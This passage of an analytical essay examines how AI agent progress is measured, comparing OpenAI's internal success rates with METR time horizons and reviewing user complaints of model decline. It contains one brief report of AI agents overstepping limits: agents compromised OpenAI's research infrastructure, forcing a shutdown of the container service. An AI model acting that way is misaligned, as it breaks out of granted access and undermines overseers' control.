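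Researchers at OpenAI nevertheless value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 out of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still be very useful if failed attempts take little time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a 23% success rate, the average time is 2.81 hours, a saving of 11 minutes. Doubling the success rate to 46% reduces the average to 2.12 hours, a saving of 53 minutes, which is almost five times as large.

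This example assumes that half an hour is enough to spot a failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating the task would waste time on average, even at the October success rate.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

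On 21 November, Naam calculated from company data of this kind that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a chart of success by task length when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast success is rising.

Naam compared both figures with 80% time horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's logs and 41 times as long as the one from Google's, which works out to nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google. He found an even larger gap, of more than 100 times, for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, though he notes that *AI 2027* predicted that real work would lag behind benchmarks.

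The 33-fold gap relies on the five-point rule for converting index scores into horizons, so it is not a direct comparison with METR's measurements. A direct comparison also gives a large gap. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's 9 minutes. Mythos Preview comes from a different company and is older than the models that OpenAI and Google were using by autumn, so these ratios may be too low for those models.

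Much of the gap may come from differences in whose time is used. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for a researcher who knows the project, a task it put at 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. That would leave a gap of about 2 to 7 times. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, which would leave a gap of about 3 times. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take, so it isn't clear how much of this correction applies.

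Messier work probably explains some of the rest. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam's comparison gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of all these differences.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of it. Amdahl's law would predict this if agents handle only some of the steps.

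### Whether success is growing more slowly

As with the maintainers' reviews, horizons can be shorter in daily work than on the benchmark and still grow as fast. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would manage tasks of a given length in daily work about a year and a half after managing them on the benchmark. Naam accepts that exponential growth overcomes such gaps quickly. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's logs grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

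The success rates for the two longer bands lead to a different conclusion. On a logistic curve, doubling the length of a task always lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. OpenAI's bands are one doubling apart, so the difference in log-odds between them gives that amount. Dividing the improvement in log-odds since March by that amount expresses the improvement in doublings of task length.

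| Log-odds of unaided success | March | October | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | −1.21 | −0.16 | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | −1.90 | −0.62 | 1.28 |
| Difference between the bands | 0.69 | 0.46 | |

The results range from 1.5 doublings (1.05 / 0.69) to 2.8 doublings (1.28 / 0.46) in seven months, or one doubling every 2.5 to 4.6 months. This is a rough calculation from four published percentages, not an estimate by OpenAI or METR. METR's 3.6 months is well inside the range, but the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 is outside it.

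OpenAI's own capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar, which is similar to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for its index since late 2024. Under the five-point rule, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI is progressing faster than other companies.

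Naam found slow growth because the curve relating success to task length became flatter. The effect of doubling a task's length fell from 0.69 to 0.46, as agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. When the curve flattens, the horizon grows quickly at low success rates and slowly at high ones. The next table uses the four percentages to illustrate this roughly. It assumes that a typical task is in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours or 5.7 hours) and extends the curves to shorter tasks.

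| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

Naam's finding is therefore compatible with a doubling time close to METR's. The 80% horizon for October matches his 16 minutes, but partly by luck, because he had adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards and this calculation does not. A researcher who gives agents half-day tasks and accepts frequent failures would have noticed a big improvement since March, while one who delegates only small jobs that agents almost always complete might have noticed very little.

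The 80% row is much less certain than the 50% row because it depends on extending the curves far below two hours. Rounding alone could put each of the four published percentages off by up to half a percentage point, so the 80% horizon could have been between 9 and 17 minutes in March and between 12 and 21 minutes in October. It might have more than doubled or even shrunk. Naam's finding is better supported than this extrapolation because he used OpenAI's month-by-month results for tasks of different lengths, but it covers only four months.

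During that period, on 20 July, OpenAI also temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant restrictions, and reports that teams had to reconfigure their workflows. Agents may have failed more often for a while because familiar commands no longer worked, which would slow the measured growth without any change in the models.

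### Why 80% success is hard to measure in logs

Some of the tasks people give agents are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agents' tools break. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for these problems, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten the horizon measured at a high success rate. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its odds of success on those tasks must be 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the logistic curve has a slope of 1, this halves the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon falls by only a fifth. If one task in five is impossible, the 80% horizon is zero, however good the agent is.

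Naam's conclusion about the level would still hold with an error of this size. If his adjustment were too small by a factor of two, the 33-fold gap would still be more than 16-fold. His conclusion about growth is less secure. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the June and October horizons by about the same factor, so the growth between them would not change. But if the share rose from 5% to 10% between those months, the measured horizon would fall by a third, cancelling more than half of a doubling. Researchers could easily cause such a rise by trying more ambitious requests as the agents improve.

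Mistakes by the classifier have a similar effect. If it mislabels one session in ten at random, a true success rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, but a true rate of 87.5% is measured as 80%. Random mistakes make agents look less reliable than they are on short tasks. But the classifier could also accept work that only looks finished, which would make the measured success rates too high. If newer agents also produce more convincing failures, the measured improvement since March would be too large as well.

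Errors in the estimated human times affect the growth rate in the middle of the curve. The bands are only a factor of two wide, but METR found that about a fifth of its own estimates made without measurement were wrong by more than a factor of four. If the classifier is no better, it must put many tasks in the wrong band. This makes the success rates in neighbouring bands more alike, so doubling a task's length appears to reduce success less than it really does, and a given improvement appears to equal more doublings. If each doubling of length really lowered the log-odds of success by 1.0 instead of 0.46 to 0.69, the doubling time would be between 5.5 and 6.7 months. The estimate of 2.5 to 4.6 months is therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

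### Changes in what people delegate

METR tests the models it compares on largely the same tasks, but the tasks in OpenAI's logs change from month to month. OpenAI warned in the November report that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate. At the rates OpenAI measured between August and October, work consisting entirely of inference and serving code would succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring training runs replaced 39% of that work, the overall rate would be 46%. In this extreme example, the change of tasks produces almost the whole rise from March to October without any improvement in the agents.

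There is some evidence of a shift in that direction. OpenAI found that researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds with the highest success rates in the November data. OpenAI measured use in tokens and didn't separate tasks by length, so it isn't clear how much these increases changed the mix of work within the two-to-four-hour band.

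Other changes probably lowered the agents' success rate. Researchers have been handing over more high-level tasks, which are likely to be harder than routine ones of the same length. They also run far more agents. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 in May. With that much capacity, researchers can try tasks that the agents will probably fail.

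This elevenfold increase means that use doubled about every six weeks, but use is not a measure of ability. Spending has risen at a similar rate. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes notes that part of the increase may come from more expensive models and changes in how agents behave. An agent that took twice as many tokens to do the same job would also raise the total.

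OpenAI could distinguish the effect of better agents from that of easier tasks by giving October's agents the tasks from March. For coding tasks, it would need to restore the code and tools as they were in March. Repeating monitoring tasks would be harder, because the training runs have finished and an agent could no longer intervene in them.

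## Complaints that a model has got worse

METR's curve follows the best new models, so it can keep rising while a product people already use gets worse. Users have complained of such declines since at least 2023. People later investigated several of these complaints and often found that something had changed. None of them confirmed the popular suspicion that a company had secretly swapped in a cheaper model, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

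### GPT-4 in 2023

By summer 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. The researchers could give the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same prompts because OpenAI offered dated versions through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
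|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the extra formatting | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |
| Looking up answers as part of an agent | 1% | 38% |
| Opinion questions answered | 98% | 22% |

The prompts asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, so the code didn't run. With the marks removed, it solved more of the 50 problems than the March version had, which means its programming had improved even though it had got worse at following that instruction.

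The paper's first version didn't include this check, and all 500 numbers in its maths test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would get full marks. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out both problems in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which is a common result of fine-tuning (additional training), and that the paper gave no evidence of lost capability.

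The 84% and 51% in the table come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description, since answering "composite" every time would score 50%. The March version, however, must have recognised at least 68% of the composites even if it got every prime right, which doesn't fit their description. This is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in that range, and the March version could apparently recognise these easier ones.

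The March version did so by working through the steps, as the prompt asked. Its answers averaged 638 characters, compared with four for the June version, which gave only an answer despite the request. When Chen and colleagues left out the request to reason step by step, the March version scored only 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore too harsh in calling the models "equally awful" at this task, but their main point holds, because a test can't show that a model has lost an ability it hardly used.

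They also accepted that this is little comfort to a user whose prompts have stopped working. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem, since nobody can build dependable software on a model that changes without notice.

### Faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

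In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude, and this time the servers were at fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.
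- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

The first bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

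In an earlier notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic had referred to "a small percentage" of requests. A small percentage of requests can still affect a large share of users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being affected. In practice the errors came in clusters, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get many errors while another got none.

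The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem. Even if every misrouted request had failed, those 0.8% of requests would have lowered an average score by less than a point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live service. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

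Specific reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the bugs. For example, users described problems with Claude Opus 3 that matched the compiler bug. On 12 September, Anthropic reversed the change for that model and added it to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the three bugs could have produced the reported symptoms without any deliberate reduction in quality.

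### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in early 2026, mainly about Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a manager at the chipmaker AMD, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Some users also shared benchmark scores that appeared to show a decline. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little on the tests the sets shared.

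Anthropic first pointed to two deliberate changes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that since February Opus 4.6 had adjusted how much it reasoned according to the task, and that since March its default setting had been "medium effort" (Fortune, 14 April 2026). On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to the change in default effort and two further changes.

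Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium on 4 March because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, and on 7 April Anthropic changed the default back to high.

The next change, on 26 March, was meant to save computation by having Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users accurately described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

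On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but in a broader set of evaluations, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse on one test. A drop that small on one test out of many could be chance, but Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

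Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the complaints, partly because many staff weren't using the public version of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments also hid the March bug from them. Willison (2026), who had been sceptical of the complaints about GPT-4, wrote that these ones were "grounded in real problems" with the software around the models. Anthropic's explanation may still be incomplete. The earliest change it lists dates from March, but Laurenzo had seen a decline since the start of the year. The February change to how Opus 4.6 reasons might account for some of that decline, though Anthropic doesn't list it as a cause.

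### The model and the product

None of the Claude Code changes affected the API. METR runs models in its own scaffold, so a time horizon measured in April would probably have been the same as one measured in February. Opus 4.6 could therefore keep its 12-hour horizon even while it lost track of tasks for people using Claude Code at work.

A benchmark tests a model in one configuration over a short period. A user gets the same model with a system prompt, an effort setting and a scaffold, on whatever server is available, and the company can change any of these without changing the model's name. It can also quantize the model, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. When a service is busy, many users suspect that the company has quantized the model or substituted a smaller one. Heavy traffic can also affect answers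 without the company intending it, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter a model's calculations.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. According to VentureBeat, an automatic router assigned each prompt to one of four versions of the model, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. Part of the router failed for much of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Users who complained about weak answers that day may well have been right, even though GPT-5 itself was working.

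Other users were upset because OpenAI had removed the older GPT-4o. Notebookcheck reports that they found GPT-5 colder and more mechanical, even if it was technically strong. Quartz quotes one user who described GPT-5 as "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Repairing the router couldn't help these people, since they disliked GPT-5 even when it worked properly. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again by Friday evening, the day after the launch.

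The two kinds of complaint call for different tests. A router fault should lower scores on questions with known answers, and the scores should recover after the repair. A preference for GPT-4o should show up when people choose between its answers and GPT-5's without knowing which is which, and it should persist after the repair. Neither test would fully measure the disappointment of people who had expected more. Axios notes that OpenAI's leaders had kept raising expectations during GPT-5's long delay. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman also promised to show users which model was answering, which would make it easier to tell a routing problem from a bad model.

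### When nobody finds a large fault

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. It assigned a full-time team to the problem, moved all staff to the public setup and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested every version of the program since 0.40, and two months of prompt changes, and found no regression.

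Part of the explanation was a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Results get worse with each summary, and a growing share of sessions included at least one. The average session could therefore get worse even if the model and the software stayed the same. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI recommends simpler setups for the best results.

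People's standards can rise too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes between pairs of models on the website Chatbot Arena, including only models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Over the whole period, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad".

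The rise appeared even when the study compared the same voters with themselves over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. Voters who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Although voters had become less willing to accept either answer, they could still tell which was better. In 2024, those who did choose a winner picked the stronger model as often as before.

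Harder questions could explain part of the rise. The data include difficulty labels but not the prompts themselves, so the study can't fully rule this out. For easy, single-question English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain all of it. The models on the site also improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

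Many complaints never get an explanation. In June 2026, users on OpenAI's forum reported that GPT-5.5 had declined, and one went back to older models for difficult work. The reply in the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* was a request for a reproducible example and a session ID. Companies are more likely to publish an investigation if they have received many complaints or found a fault, so readers can't tell from the published cases how often users are right.

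### How outsiders can detect a real change

The same model gives different answers to the same prompt, so anyone who suspects a decline can start by running a fixed prompt several times. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in eight of ten runs in March and five of ten in April. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference by pooling the 20 results, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups of ten, and counting how often the groups differ by at least three successes. That happens in 35% of the splits, so these results are weak evidence of a decline. Detecting a small decline takes far more runs than most people would do by hand.

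Running a whole benchmark repeatedly is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes in a model. The method sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages repeated samples from two periods and applies a permutation test to the difference. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions.

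Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. None of the 37 were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although the average rate across all providers would have implied about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable, but the test didn't cover ChatGPT, and neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers. When the researchers asked providers about suspected changes, two wouldn't give details and two others didn't reply.

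Outsiders can also run their own copy of an open model and compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses such a comparison to detect providers that serve a heavily quantized version, even if they do so for only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the trade-off in all these methods between false alarms, missed changes and cost.

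These tests can show that a model has changed, but a change in log probabilities doesn't mean that its answers are worse. They also wouldn't have detected the Claude Code problems, which were outside the API. A user would need to detect those by repeating the same tasks in Claude Code itself and recording the date, program version, model and effort setting each time. The March bug, for instance, should appear only between 26 March and 10 April, and only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. A log of ordinary work is less useful because the tasks change as well.

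If people judge the results, their standards may change between tests. Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for a general rise in voters' harshness by using votes on other, unchanged models over the same period. With this correction, the average trend in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Someone testing a suspected decline could make a similar correction by including answers from an open model stored on their own computer.

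## Why users may not notice a measured improvement

A model can also get better without its users noticing. Dean Valentine is a founder of ZeroPath, a start-up that uses language models to search large programs for security flaws. In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, published on 24 March 2025, five days after METR's time-horizon study, he wrote that new models had barely helped his company since the previous August. In 2024, switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved its results so much that its internal test began to saturate. The next two versions of Claude brought smaller gains, and OpenAI's reasoning models brought none. Other founders told Valentine that they too had seen new models get excellent benchmark scores and then do a mediocre job in their products.

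In the LessWrong discussion of his post, *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, commenters reported widely varying experiences. Another security tester had also seen little benefit from OpenAI's models, but suspected that the models needed different prompts. Someone who evaluates models at OpenAI thought the gains were large but narrow, with evidence that was overwhelming for maths and tightly defined programming but weaker for vaguer tasks. A market researcher reported that AI tools had become able to automate roughly half of the firm's work within about six months.

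ZeroPath's experience later changed. When a reader asked about it after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, someone, apparently Valentine, replied that things were "completely different" and that the flaws the newest Codex models were finding were "crazy". *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), which the company published in April 2026, reported less impressive results. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 functions with known flaws and on their repaired versions. With the best of four set-ups, the model flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one in 23% of pairs. GPT-4 had managed 13% on a simpler question in a 2024 study. Opus 4.6 still missed more than 70% of the known flaws and raised many probable false alarms.

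The security firm Forescout found that 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research in 2025 and none did in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Counts of the flaws that companies find are weaker evidence of AI progress. They can also rise because companies spend far more on looking, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

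### ChatGPT users and programmers

In December 2025, The Information reported a similar lack of reaction among ordinary ChatGPT users. An OpenAI employee said that in earlier years every big upgrade to the underlying model had brought a surge in use. The number of users kept growing in 2025, but several employees said that smarter models didn't seem to matter to most users. The employees were interpreting how people used ChatGPT, so their account doesn't show whether users could have told the old and new answers apart.

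Most of these users had also never tried the models that were improving fastest. Before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Sam Altman quoted by Willison (2025). That share then rose to 7%, and the share among Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. GPT-5's router was supposed to send hard questions to a reasoning model automatically, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router reduced daily use because people preferred quick answers to better ones.

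Programmers use the stronger models more, but surveys usually ask them about trust, not progress. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of 49,000 developers, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow (2025) called this level of trust an all-time low. In the 2026 survey, almost half said they trusted AI when they could easily check its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so their results don't show a trend, and Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) notes that the respondents are volunteers, not a random sample.

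A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, comes closer to asking about quality. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience. Experienced developers probably compare the AI with a higher standard, so it may take a much better model to impress them. The survey also found that 76% of regular AI users thought they coded faster, but developers in METR's trial had misjudged whether AI sped them up.

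### When impressions run ahead

Users can also perceive more progress than the benchmarks measure. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates a turning point in AI-assisted programming to November 2025, the month Opus 4.5 came out. A programmer quoted by Willison (2026) thought coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

METR measured no change so abrupt. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 1.5 times GPT-5's. METR first measured its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier. The change wasn't obvious on release day either. Willison titled his review *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025).

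Fowler quotes Willison's later explanation that a small improvement had crossed "an invisible capability line". This could happen if, for example, a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. Delegating the task then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds in more than half of its attempts. A modest improvement in the success rate, from 45% to 55%, would lead a sensible programmer to switch from never delegating the task to always delegating it, although the average saving at 55% is only three minutes.

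### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Many requests leave little room for improvement. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites choosing a film and naming the oldest president. Suppose a model answers such questions correctly 99% of the time, and a new model doubles the odds of success. The error rate would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. Someone who asks ten questions a day would get a wrong answer every 20 days instead of every ten, and would have to recognise the wrong answers to notice the difference.

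This could explain much of the indifference among ChatGPT users, but not Valentine's experience. In the discussion of his post, he wrote that the models' performance levelled off well below that of a professional. His tasks may have been too hard to reveal the improvement. One commenter thought the work he described would take an expert at least a few days. The next table applies METR's logistic curve, with a slope of 1, to a task that takes a person 16 hours.

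| Model's 50% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3% |
| 1 hour (about Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 6% |
| 5 hours (about Claude Opus 4.5) | 24% |
| 12 hours (about Claude Opus 4.6) | 43% |

ZeroPath would barely have noticed a doubling from 30 minutes to an hour, but the later doublings would have been hard to miss. Steady progress could therefore have produced both Valentine's disappointment in March 2025 and the later enthusiasm. The percentages are only illustrative, because searching for security flaws differs from most of METR's tasks.

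### Harder work for better models

Users may also assign longer tasks as models improve. On METR's curve, the success rate depends on the ratio of the horizon to the length of the task, so it stays the same if both double. Suppose a programmer gives 30-minute tasks to a model with a one-hour horizon. With a slope of 1, a third of them fail. A year later, the horizon is four hours and the programmer assigns two-hour tasks, so a third still fail. If the programmer had moved only to one-hour tasks, the failure rate would have dropped to 20%.

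In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa argues that when a model needs human help half as often, each failure will probably be more complex and so take more work to fix. He gives this as a reason why doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation.

There is plenty of evidence that people delegate more work. In the JetBrains survey, more than half of the developers who used coding agents said that agents had helped with over 60% of their tasks in the past month. Uber gives agents more than 70% of its requests for code changes, according to Libnanews, though the requests vary greatly in size. But delegating more work doesn't necessarily mean delegating harder work. Researchers at OpenAI did hand over more high-level work, but success still rose among tasks of similar length, so harder requests hadn't cancelled out the improvement.

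People who keep track of what they ask for can see progress even if their failure rate stays level. A programmer quoted by Willison kept trying to "break" Opus and Codex with jobs that would take months by hand, and was impressed when the models completed them. A gradual shift to harder requests is unlikely to explain Valentine's complaint, because ZeroPath tried new models on its own internal test. The shift is a better explanation for the impressions of people who use a chatbot every day and never repeat last year's requests.

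### Gains in other people's fields

AI may have improved less in a user's own field than in those that benchmarks cover. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that scores on tests of operating a computer had roughly doubled in six months. But in Kirgis's own use, the models were still so slow that most people would rather do the tasks themselves. Kwa mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two hours or more on METR's software tasks, but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

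Results can be uneven within software too. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong post of METR's announcement, noted that the model solved only about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, most of which were about cybersecurity, but about half of those between four and 16 hours long. These are small groups of tasks, but the pattern is the reverse of the fitted curve, which predicts less success on longer tasks. A security specialist with three-hour tasks could have found Opus 4.5 less useful than a programmer with eight-hour tasks.

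This explanation also fits ZeroPath's experience in early 2025, when the new reasoning models were improving fastest at maths and tightly defined programming tasks. A commenter in the discussion of Valentine's post guessed that AI companies were investing less in security, which is less profitable and more likely to worry governments.

### How many tasks it takes to notice a doubling

One person's results are noisy even in a field where models are improving quickly, as the first horizons METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest. The model had a 50% success rate at 289 minutes (log-odds of 0) and an 80% success rate at 27 minutes (log-odds of 1.39). The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.4 doublings, so the log-odds fell by about 0.4 per doubling of task length. A new model with twice the horizon and an equally steep curve would have a 60% success rate on a 289-minute task instead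 of 50%.

To tell whether such a difference is real, researchers often choose a sample large enough for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test would detect a real difference of that size 80% of the time, and would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The number of tasks needed for each model is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

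where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. For 50% and 60%, n is about 390. Someone who gives an agent four such tasks every working day would need more than four months to try 390 on a single model. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so the next doubling would probably arrive first.

| Length of task | Growth in horizon | Success rate | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
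| 289 min (the old horizon) | 2 times | 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| 289 min | 4 times | 50% to 69% | about 100 |
| 289 min | 8 times | 50% to 77% | about 50 |
| 18 min (a sixteenth of the old horizon) | 2 times | 83% to 88% | about 800 |

The better model can easily look worse on a small number of tasks. If a user tries each model on 20 borderline tasks, the new one will do worse about a fifth of the time and tie about a tenth of the time. A user's first week with a new model, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about progress.

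The figure of 390 depends on Opus 4.5's flat curve, which may partly be noise. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steeper curve, a doubling would raise success from 50% to 67%, and about 130 tasks per model would be enough. Giving both models the same tasks also reduces the number needed. If the new model solved 15% of tasks that the old one failed, and failed 5% that the old one solved, about 155 shared tasks would be enough to detect the 10-point difference. Users can also judge how good an answer is, which gives them more information than whether it passed. But few people give two models the same work or record the results.

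Walker's test shows how much one model's results can vary between runs. Opus 4.6 went through all the functions three times with each set-up. With the best set-up, its total score stayed between 23% and 25%, but of the 175 pairs it judged correctly at least once, it got only 49 right every time. Someone who tested it on a favourite example could easily see it fail one day and succeed the next, and conclude that the model had changed.

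### Blind votes on pairs of answers

Chatbot Arena overcomes the problem of small samples by pooling blind votes from many people. It turns the votes into ratings, much like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter who picks a winner prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

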